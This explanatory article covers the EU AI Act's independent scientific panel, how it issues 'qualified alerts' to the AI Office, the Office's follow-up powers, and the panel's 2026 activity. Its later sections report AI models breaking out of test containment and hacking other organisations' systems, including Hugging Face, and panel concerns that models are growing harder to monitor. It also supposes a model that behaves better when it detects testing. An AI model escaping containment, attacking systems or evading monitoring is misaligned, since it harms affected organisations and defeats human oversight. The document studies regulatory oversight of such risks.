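# Independent scientific panels that alert regulators to dangerous AI capabilities

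## What an expert alert panel is

An expert alert panel is a group of outside scientists who tell a public authority when they judge that a danger has grown serious enough for it to act. The authority keeps the legal powers, such as demanding documents, restricting a product or declaring an emergency. Public health agencies and medicines regulators have worked with similar expert committees for decades, but the arrangement is new for artificial intelligence. The European Union's 2024 AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who may send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, called a "qualified alert". The AI Office is the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026) announced the appointment of the first 60 members.

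### Why a regulator would want outside scientists

The simplest reason for such a panel is that the regulator lacks expertise. EU laws open with recitals, which explain the lawmakers' reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 151* justifies the panel by the need for up-to-date technical knowledge, which the AI Office needs to monitor general-purpose models, and adds that national authorities should be able to call on the same experts. The Commission's page about the panel lists its members' fields, including the evaluation of model capabilities, offensive cyber risks, AI companies' own security and the measurement of computing power. These fields are new, and a ministry cannot staff them from its usual pool of lawyers and economists. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome and a member of the panel, gave a more strategic reason in Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti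 UE per governare l'AI*, saying that scientific capacity is one of Europe's main resources and that the panel is a way of organising it.

The AI Office has some scientists of its own, but they are not entirely separate from the panel. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Abate's name is also on the Commission's published list of panel members.

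Politics can also make it hard for officials to speak up about a danger they know of. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that when the AI Office began to enforce the Act, the Commission had just announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Many of the leading AI developers are also American, so a finding against one of them would become part of the same dispute. Officials can cite a warning from independent scientists when they act. The warning may also make inaction harder to defend, at least if outsiders learn of it. For this reason, panel members may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone when they carry out their tasks, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's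 *Article 68*.

The companies also know far more about their models than the regulator does, so the regulator has to ask them for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including whether outsiders evaluate the models and how companies monitor them after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not yet published detailed summaries of their training data.

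Outside scientists do not solve this last problem. A professor has no more access to an unreleased model than an EU official, and probably less, since the official can compel a company to reply. The professor may still help by noticing that a published test result or incident report looks wrong and knowing which documents would settle the matter, but would still know much less than the company.

### Deciding, advising and raising the alarm

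Governments use experts in at least three different roles, and much confusion about expert panels comes from running them together.

Some experts make decisions themselves. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, for example, includes economists from outside the Bank and sets the interest rate by vote. Far more often, experts only give advice when asked, and an official chooses the question and the timing, then makes the decision. An expert with a right of alarm has more power than an adviser but less than a decision-maker. Such experts choose when to speak and on what subject, and can raise matters the regulator might have preferred to leave alone, but they have no say in what the regulator then does.

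A single body can hold more than one of these roles, as the EU panel does. Most of its work under Article 68 is advice. It helps the AI Office develop methods for testing models, advises on which models belong in which legal class, and assists national market surveillance authorities (the bodies that police products on sale) when they ask. The Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel also has the right to raise an alarm, but the Act does not let it decide anything about a model.

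The lawmakers wanted alerts to have consequences. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But the binding text, the European Commission's *Article 90*, only permits follow-up, providing that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

People outside the panel can also raise an alarm with the AI Office. The Brussels Times mentions a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build products on someone else's model. Unlike an individual complaint, a qualified alert represents the reasoned view of a majority of the panel.

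### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for these systems, from banned practices to uses with little or no risk. Separate rules cover models. The Commission's answers to common questions about the Act explain that a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

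The legal definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. Large models that generate text, images or video are typical examples. The Act places its duties on the model's provider, whether or not the provider is based in the EU. The provider is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

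The phrase "significant generality" is open to interpretation, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb based on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission will generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 of these operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

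Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give firms that build on the model enough information to understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act relaxes some of these duties for models that developers release freely under open-source licences.

A smaller class of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm in the Union from the most capable models. Examples given by The Brussels Times include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers of these models must evaluate them with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft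 and tampering. These duties also apply to providers of open-source models in this class.

The basic test for entering this class, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish case by case, a model is presumed to have such capabilities under the Act if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This is a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Ten thousand computers, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would need about twelve days to complete that many.

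The provider can contest this presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that the model lacks the presumed capabilities. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

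The compute threshold probably appealed to lawmakers because a provider can estimate a model's compute before training ends, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But compute measures the resources used in training rather than the abilities that cause concern. Better training methods could give a model below the threshold the abilities of one above it. A dangerous ability might also be discovered only after release, even when nobody disputes how much compute the model used.

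For the first of these cases, the Act provides a second route, called designation. The Commission can decide that a model presents systemic risk even though it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The criteria include the size of the model and its training data, the number of registered users, how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use. Experts are needed because weighing these criteria against each other takes judgement that reading off a compute figure does not.

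The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, only since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The EU panel and its older relatives

The EU scientific panel is one of three advisory bodies, alongside the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Board is made up of the member states, and the Forum represents industry, civil society and academia. The Commission selects the panel's members for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as their chair. The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model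 "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The second ground adds nothing for a model that everyone already agrees is above the compute threshold, so an alert about the best-known models would have to rest on the first. The panel must give reasons for its suspicion but needs far less than proof, and the AI Office decides how to respond.

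The Emergency Committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) works under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on the cross-border spread of disease. WHO's Director-General convenes it for a particular outbreak and draws its members from a roster of experts. They advise on whether the outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated international response. They also advise on what countries should do in the meantime. The Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC.

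The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines, vaccines and many medical devices may go on sale, has standing advisory committees, each for a field such as vaccines or cancer drugs. The agency calls a meeting when it wants outside advice, often about a single product that a company has asked it to approve, and writes the questions for the committee. A typical question is whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a certain group of patients. The members discuss the evidence and usually vote, but the FDA makes the final decision.

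The EU panel differs from these two older bodies mainly in who can start the process. WHO and the FDA normally convene their own advisers, so they control both the timing and the question. The EU panel's founding rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), allow members to begin preparing a qualified alert "at any time" and on their own initiative. The Commission could always have opened an inquiry into a model by itself, but now the panel can also bring models up for formal consideration.

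This affects what one can infer from a panel's silence. If no Emergency Committee has given a view on an outbreak, the Director-General probably never convened one. If the EU panel issues no alert about a model, its members may have examined it closely and found nothing to worry about, failed to agree, or never looked. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which.

The United Nations has a body with a similar name, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members assess research on AI's capabilities and risks and report to the UN's member states. They can publish a warning, but no UN agency has the power to inspect a model or order a company to withdraw it. The panel therefore has no regulator to alert, and any warning would have to take effect through national governments and public opinion.

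## How the EU panel issues a qualified alert

Article 68 of the AI Act makes it one of the panel's tasks to alert the AI Office to possible risks from general-purpose models. Article 90 sets the conditions for a qualified alert and lists what it must contain. The European Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 sets out the procedure, but it has only two short articles on alerts and leaves many details to rules of procedure that the panel must adopt.

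The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but seems not to have changed Article 68 or Article 90. Mondaq's summary lists no change to either, though it could have left out a small edit. The amendments mostly give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. They also put the AI Office in charge of many systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include some well-known chatbots. An alert must still concern a model, so a panel member worried about a chatbot would have to argue that the danger came from the underlying model.

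### The grounds for an alert

The panel can send an alert under Article 90 if there is a concrete risk at Union level or if a model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the panel "may" send an alert on either ground, so it has no duty to send one. Neither the AI Office nor a member state can oblige it to.

The Act does not define a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", so the panel will have to interpret the phrase. The natural reading is that members must be able to name the harm and explain how the model could cause it. Evidence that a particular model can break into software used by hospitals across Europe would qualify, but a general worry that AI is advancing too fast would not. The words "at Union level" presumably exclude harm to a small group of people or a single town. Since companies offer most large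 models online throughout the EU, this condition probably has more to do with the size of the harm than its location.

Some worrying discoveries would be hard to fit into this wording. If researchers found that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, that would cast doubt on every safety test of the model. But it is not a harm in itself, so the panel would have to argue that the good behaviour may be hiding a specific risk. Slow social harms are also hard to fit, because it is rarely clear how much one model contributes to them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has begun to plan work on loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Members will probably find it easier to describe a concrete risk from cyberattacks than from manipulation.

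The wording of this ground extends to any general-purpose model, though its scope is slightly unclear. The heading of Article 90 refers to "systemic risks", and the list of required contents mentions the provider of a "model with systemic risk", which might suggest that the panel can only send alerts about models already in that class. This narrower reading is hard to defend, because the panel can also use an alert to propose adding a model to the class.

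The ground based on Article 51 is most useful for a model that belongs in the systemic-risk class but is not yet there. One possibility is that a provider has passed the compute threshold of 10^25 operations without telling the Commission. Outsiders can sometimes work this out. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that had trained on 10 trillion tokens would come out at

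6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just above the threshold. Both inputs might be estimates, and a modest error in either could put the true figure below the line. A calculation like this could hardly prove that the provider had broken the law, but it would be a respectable reason to suspect that the model met the conditions.

The other possibility is a model that falls below the threshold but is as capable as those above it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of Article 51, such a model meets the conditions when the Commission has decided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Read literally, this is circular, because the panel could send an alert only after the Commission had made the decision that the alert was supposed to prompt. The sensible reading is that the panel needs reason to suspect that the model would meet the Commission's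 criteria.

### How much evidence the panel needs

The Act does not define "reason to suspect", but in ordinary usage a person can have reason to suspect something without thinking it more likely than not. The panel has to set out the facts and explain its reasons, so a hunch would not be enough, but one well-documented test result might be, even if it could have an innocent explanation.

A good argument for setting the standard this low is that if the panel had to prove its case first, it would often need the documents that its alert might lead the Commission to request from the company.

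A mistaken alert can hurt a company, especially if customers or investors hear of it. In the recitals of its implementing regulation, the Commission justifies requiring a majority vote by the "possible implications of a qualified alert for a provider". The rules therefore guard against careless alerts mainly through the number of experts who must agree, and much less through the amount of evidence they need.

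### Preparing an alert and voting on it

For most of the panel's work, the Commission consults the Chair and then chooses members, considering their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. It may also appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. Members may decide for themselves to prepare an alert without these steps. The regulation sets no minimum number of members for starting an alert, so one member can presumably start alone. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the AI Office or the provider that an alert is being prepared.

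The early evidence will often be public, such as a company's own test reports, academic papers and news of incidents. Members can also test a released model themselves, and Article 90 expressly allows the panel to include information it has gathered on its own initiative. To get confidential documents from the company, they have to go through the AI Office, under a separate procedure that requires the support of a third of the panel.

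The panel can also collect evidence at a "thematic hearing" with stakeholders, which could include companies, independent researchers and organisations that use the models. At least three members must request a hearing, and the Chair then decides whether to ask the Secretariat to organise it. The AI Office runs the Secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.

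This publicity makes hearings better suited to broad subjects than to suspicions about a particular model. A hearing on how much AI helps people attack computer networks could give the panel background for several later alerts. But a hearing on whether one named model can break into hospital systems would warn the provider before the panel had voted, and might also point attackers towards the model.

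The regulation requires a simple majority of the panel's members, rather than of votes cast, to approve a draft alert. A full panel of 60 therefore needs 31 votes in favour, and abstaining or not voting has the same effect as voting against. If a member resigned, 30 votes from the remaining 59 members would be enough until the Commission appointed a replacement.

Besides their chair, the members have already nominated Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The regulation requires a simple majority of all members for both recommendations, the same as for an alert, though the nominations were surely less contentious than an accusation against a company would be.

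### Sending the alert and waiting for a decision

The alert must contain a point of contact for the provider, a description of the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and any other information it considers relevant. The contact requirement is easy to meet when the provider is a large company, but it could be a real obstacle if an anonymous group had put the model online, and Article 90 makes no exception for that case. The panel does not have to estimate how likely the harm is or recommend a measure, but it would often be wise to do both, since the officials who read the alert will have to decide quickly what to do.

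The panel sends the alert and its supporting evidence through a secure electronic interface, which the AI Office must provide. Security matters because an alert may describe in detail how to misuse a model. The interface must also let users correct, modify, withdraw and close alerts. An alert may soon need changing if, for example, the company fixes the problem within days or another laboratory fails to reproduce the test result. But the regulation does not specify who may withdraw or modify an alert, or whether 31 members would have to vote again.

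Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must evaluate it and decide whether to launch any measures, such as a formal request for information from the provider. If it decides against all of them, it must close the alert. An investigation that follows the decision could take much longer than two weeks.

This two-week deadline is considerably weaker because it runs only from receipt of a complete alert. At any time before its decision, the AI Office may require more information to substantiate the alert, which then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. The two weeks then appear to start again, so the AI Office could request information on the thirteenth day and still have a full two weeks after receiving it. The regulation does not limit the number of these requests and sets no penalty for a late decision.

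Such requests will often be reasonable, since an official about to question a company on the basis of one experiment should want to know how it was run. But the rule also lets the AI Office demand stronger evidence than "reason to suspect" requires, by treating the alert as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation gives the panel no way to appeal if it thinks the AI Office is asking for too much.

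Under the regulation, the AI Office addresses its questions about an alert to the "requesting member", although the alert comes from the panel as a whole. The phrase probably comes from the regulation's rules on requests for company information, which contain an almost identical sentence and under which a single rapporteur does make the request. For alerts, the wording leaves unclear who should reply and whether that person could add facts that the other members had not seen when they voted.

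### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a new model on Monday 1 February 2027. The company has already notified the Commission that the model is above the compute threshold, and it reports that its safeguards stop the model from helping with cyberattacks.

A panel member who studies computer security tests the model that week. She sets up an isolated copy of a program that many European hospitals use to manage patient records, and describes a recently discovered flaw in the program to the model. The model writes code that breaks into the copy in nine out of ten attempts. The company's previous model succeeded in one out of ten. She shows the results to two colleagues on the panel on Monday 8 February, and they decide to prepare an alert, which they can do without anyone's permission.

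The three could ask the Chair for a hearing, but they decide against it because the hospitals have not yet repaired the flaw and the hearing's conclusions would be public. They also have to choose a ground for the alert. Since the model is already in the systemic-risk class, they argue that it poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level. The risk is concrete because they can name the program and describe the attack, and it is at Union level because hospitals in many member states use the program.

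Another member objects that a skilled attacker could have written the same code without help, so the model may add little to the danger. The drafters reply that the model would let far more people carry out the attack, and they add a short test in which computer science students with no security training succeeded with the model's help and failed without it. The test is too small to prove much, but it gives the other members a reason for suspicion that they can examine.

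The authors send the draft to all 60 members on Thursday 18 February and ask for votes within a week. By 25 February, 33 members have voted in favour and 9 against, and 18 have not replied. The alert needs 31 votes, a majority of all members, so it passes with two to spare. If three of its supporters had not replied, it would have failed with 30 votes in favour and 9 against.

The panel submits the alert on 26 February, so the AI Office has until 12 March to decide. On 10 March, the AI Office asks for the full records of the experiments and a comparison with other models already on sale, and the alert now counts as incomplete. The panel needs two weeks to run the comparison and sends it on 24 March. The new deadline is 7 April, which is 40 days after the panel submitted the alert and 65 days after the company released the model.

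The company strengthened its safeguards on 17 March, and the model now succeeds in only three attempts out of ten. The authors think the alert is still justified but its figures are out of date, so they want to modify it. Some of the 33 members who voted for the original might not have supported the weaker version. The regulation is unclear on whether the authors must consult them.

On 7 April the AI Office must either close the alert or inform the AI Board and then launch a measure, such as a request for the company's internal test results. By then, anyone who wanted to misuse the original version of the model would have had more than six weeks to do so before the company strengthened its safeguards.

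The panel took 25 days from the release to submit an alert, which would be fast for 60 people with other jobs, and the members who wrote it took 14 days to answer the AI Office's questions, so most of this delay was not due to slow officials. An alert could move faster if members had agreed in advance, in the rules of procedure, on a short voting period for urgent cases and on what evidence to attach.

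### The rules of procedure

The panel adopts its rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members. The rules must cover how the panel carries out its tasks, how it applies the principles of independence and confidentiality, and how members vote. The panel must review the rules at least every two years. The rules may also add more specific procedures for alerts. These could perhaps include a higher majority, since the regulation requires "at least" a simple one, but they could not lower that requirement.

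The panel cannot write these rules alone. The Secretariat has to propose them and agree to the final version, and the AI Office is half of the Secretariat. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, therefore has a veto over the rules for producing them. The Secretariat does have a practical interest in workable rules, since it will have to run the votes and handle the documents. But an AI Office that wanted few alerts could resist a fast procedure for urgent cases without opposing any particular alert.

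The most important choice may concern the "silence procedure", which the regulation says the voting rules must cover. Under this procedure, a proposal usually passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The regulation doesn't explicitly allow or forbid using it for alerts. If the panel could do so, the 18 members in the example who never replied would no longer count against the alert. But the 9 opponents could still have objected, and the panel would then have needed an ordinary vote. A provider might also argue that silence is not a decision by a majority of the members.

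The rules could also settle how many votes an alert needs when members stand aside because of a conflict of interest. If six did so, the panel might still need 31 votes, or it might need only 28 of the remaining 54. The regulation refers to "the members of the scientific panel", which favours 31. On that reading, each member who stands aside makes an alert harder to adopt.

The Commission does not appear to have published rules of procedure for the panel by late November 2026, although the regulation requires it to do so without undue delay. Its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, has the members' biographies, declarations of interests, and signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment, but no rules. Its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November does not mention any either. The panel may not have adopted rules yet, or the Commission may not have put them online.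 Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Advisory Forum adopted its own rules on 16 November and that the AI Board endorsed new ones at its meeting on 18 November. The rules of these two related bodies do not apply to the panel.

The panel could probably issue an alert without rules of procedure, because the regulation already sets the majority needed and makes the more specific procedures for alerts optional. Members would have to improvise the rest, including who calls the vote and how long it stays open, and a provider that wanted to discredit the alert could attack those choices.

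## What the AI Office can do after an alert, and the record so far

The AI Office must evaluate every complete alert from the panel, but no rule requires the Commission to intervene. Article 90(2) provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter.

The Commission can use any of these powers without an alert. A newspaper report or a complaint could prompt it to begin a process that ends in a fine. An alert adds a reasoned case by experts and a deadline for the first decision, but it does not lower the standard of proof for later steps. The harsher measures require much more than a reason to suspect a danger, and officials will usually have to collect the evidence themselves.

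### Demanding documents

Article 91 allows the Commission to send a provider a formal request for information. The Commission can ask for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and anything else it needs to check whether the provider is following the rules. It does not have to show that anything has gone wrong, but it must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and by when, and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

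Because the request has to concern compliance, the AI Office must turn the panel's safety concern into a question about a legal duty. This is easy for a model in the systemic-risk class, because its provider has to assess and reduce serious risks. In the hypothetical case of the model that could break into hospital software, the AI Office could ask how the company had tested for cyberattacks and why it thought its safeguards were adequate. The provider of a smaller model has few duties beyond documentation and copyright, so the AI Office would have less to ask about. It could at least ask for the compute figures to find out whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

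The AI Office may hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. This could clear up a simple misunderstanding within days, but it could also give an uncooperative company more time.

### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. To check whether the provider complies with the Act, it must first have requested information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. It can skip that step when investigating systemic risks at Union level, and Article 92 specifically mentions qualified alerts as an occasion for such an investigation. Skipping the step could save weeks when a dangerous model is already on sale, but the AI Office can do so only for models classed as having systemic risk.

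The provider must give the evaluators access to the model, either through the interface its business customers use or through other technical means, and the Commission can also ask for the source code. In the hospital case, the Commission could appoint the panel member who discovered the problem to do the testing, since she already has a working test. It might be wiser to choose somebody else, because the company would object to having its model evaluated by the person who made the claim against it.

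Evaluations take skilled people, and the AI Office does not have many. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, but they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The two teams would have to fit an alert around their existing work, and the AI Office might be tempted to close a plausible one because nobody was free to test the model.

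### Changing a model or taking it off the market

Article 93 allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them.

The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. An alert cannot replace that evaluation, even if the panel attaches excellent tests of its own. Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, although that is a far more drastic step. A company could still argue in the EU courts that a withdrawal without any evaluation was disproportionate, and it might well win.

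The provider can also offer to fix the problem itself. If it does so during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make its promises legally binding and close the matter. If alerts ever become common, many of the well-founded ones will probably end this way, because the company avoids a finding against it and the Commission avoids a long case.

Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off access. If the developer has released the model openly, people will have downloaded copies that an order to the developer does not remove.

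### Designating a model

The Commission can respond to an alert about a model below the compute threshold by designating the model under Articles 51 and 52. It must show that the model is equivalent to the most advanced models in capabilities or impact, but it does not have to show that the model has harmed anyone or that the provider has broken a rule.

Designation brings the provider under the stricter duties for systemic-risk models and allows the AI Office to investigate the risks directly under Article 92. It does not change the model or restrict its sale. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider only after six months and with new reasons.

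Article 51 refers to designation after any qualified alert, while Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete identifiable risk. Yet the panel would most naturally propose a designation on the other ground, that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. This mismatch is unlikely to stop the Commission, which can designate a model on its own initiative. A careful panel would still cite both grounds where it could, to leave the provider one fewer argument against designation.

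### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can also fine one that fails to answer a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

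The maximum fine of €35 million or 7% cited in some news reports is for other breaches of the Act. It applies, for example, to the ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, described in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Selling a dangerous model is not in itself an offence. If the panel correctly identified a danger that the provider had competently looked for and missed, the Commission could demand changes, but it could fine the provider only if it refused to make them. Evidence that a company had ignored its own test results would therefore support a fine better than further proof that its model was dangerous. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

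### From the panel's appointment to the first requests

The Commission originally expected alerts to be useful before it had most of these powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on them from August 2025 to August 2026. It did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

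The panel had held its first meeting by 31 July, according to The Brussels Times. By then the Commission was dealing with its first serious incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, had hacked into other organisations' systems during tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. One official added that the Commission might follow up more formally.

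Some thought this was not enough. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had met the OpenAI incident with "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had joined an open letter asking for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first requests for information on 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data (reported by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq's article had put the second group alone at more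 than 30 companies, but Rhein-Zeitung gives that number for all recipients, which fits Virkkunen's figures better. Some of the recipients were Chinese. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models.

The panel may have advised on these August requests, but the Commission has not said so. The earliest panel contribution it describes dates from October.

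### The panel's work in October and November

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, the agenda covered incidents in which companies lost control of models, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen described the requests the AI Office had already sent. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one subject of these requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

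The members gave Virkkunen their own warnings, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises from a report by the broadcaster Euronews. They said that the leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models despite inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also thought that more capable models tend to stray further from what their designers intended.

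Expert panels exist to give regulators warnings like these, but they were not a qualified alert. As reported, the warnings concerned the whole industry and did not identify any particular model as a risk.

After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission reported on 25 November that the AI Office had asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices as a result. According to a news report that Uuk summarised on 24 November, a Commission spokesperson had described a new round of questions in nearly the same terms, so these were probably the same requests. In the new round, the AI Office also asked about reports that the latest models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject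 from the panel's October agenda.

This is the panel's first known influence on the Commission's enforcement, but its extent is unclear because the Commission has not published the requests or said which questions came from the panel. The members may have changed the direction of the inquiry or refined questions that officials would have asked anyway. The question about monitoring is the most likely sign of their influence, but the AI Office follows the same research and could have thought of it independently.

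Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the panel's chair, presented its work to the member states on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office told the members about its enforcement actions and the priorities it needed scientific help with, and invited them to propose further topics to discuss with it.

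None of the Commission's accounts of these meetings mentions a qualified alert, and no alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. By far the most likely explanation is that the panel has not yet sent one, given how recently it started its detailed work. The panel could also have sent an alert in confidence. If the AI Office then closed it, outsiders might never have heard of it, because the AI Office has no duty to explain such a decision.

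As far as is publicly known, the Commission has only used its power to request information from providers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders in November to make sure the Commission would go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to become able to check companies' claims about compute and test results for itself, since the strictest duties depend on what providers declare.

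### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the answer could limit any future alert. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies and that the answer was unclear.

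Bot Mutiny recounts that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought lawmakers never imagined that a model might escape from a test, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as the company putting the model into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because the incident affected customers in the EU.

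Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, because "placing on the market" normally means supplying a product, and a company that loses control of a model has not offered it to anyone. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a law about large-scale harm would be strange if it ignored harm that had already reached European companies. The Commission also has an argument that does not depend on the escape. A company with other models on the market already has duties concerning those models, and poor security in its laboratory may be evidence that it is not meeting them.

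The question affects the panel because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Suppose a member learned that an unreleased model had broken out of a test and attacked a hospital. The provider could argue that the panel had no right to send an alert about it. The panel could try to show that a released model had the same weakness, but it would need evidence. The Commission could also accept the alert under its own broader reading of the Act and leave the provider to challenge it in court.

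### Why there has been no known alert

The panel may have sent no alert because none was needed. The companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the panel could have, and the AI Office was already sending the companies questions, so an alert would have told it little new. The panel's members worked with the officials and got their own questions into a binding request within about six weeks of the October meeting. They did not have to find 31 votes or prove that the Act covers accidents during testing.

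This kind of cooperation also suits experts who are unsure what they have found. A panel member who wonders whether a company has hidden other incidents can suggest asking about them. To raise the same concern in an alert, the panel would have to name a model and give its reasons for suspecting a concrete risk before it knew whether there were any other incidents.

The power may also be too hard to use. The members first met in person almost six months after their appointment, and they may still have no rules of procedure. The trends they described in October do not meet the Act's requirement of a concrete risk from a particular model. The incidents that might have met it occurred in testing, and it is unclear how far the Act applies there. Members who considered an alert could reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth the effort.

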